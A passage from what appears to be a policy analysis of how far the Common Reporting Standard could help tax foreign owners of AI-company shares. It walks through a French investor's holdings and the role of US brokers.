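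Even these figures are upper limits for what bank reports from abroad could help tax, because many foreign owners hold American shares through a bank in their own country and some of the funds in between are exempt. If the other large AI companies have similar owners, the regime could help tax only a minority of AI capital, even if every bank reported perfectly. For the rest, the tax authority can already find the owner, the law exempts the owner, or both.

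The United States largely determines how much of that minority the regime reaches, because many foreign owners probably hold their shares with an American broker. If the United States joined the CRS, the broker would have to report the French investor's name, his $10 million balance and his sale. The broker would also have to name him as the owner of the Delaware company, because the company would count as passive. Of the five arrangements, only the tokens in his own wallet would still go unreported.

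Joining the CRS would not affect the American founders, who own much larger stakes. Their holdings are already public, and France has no claim to tax them. Only American lawmakers can decide whether to tax their gains before they sell.
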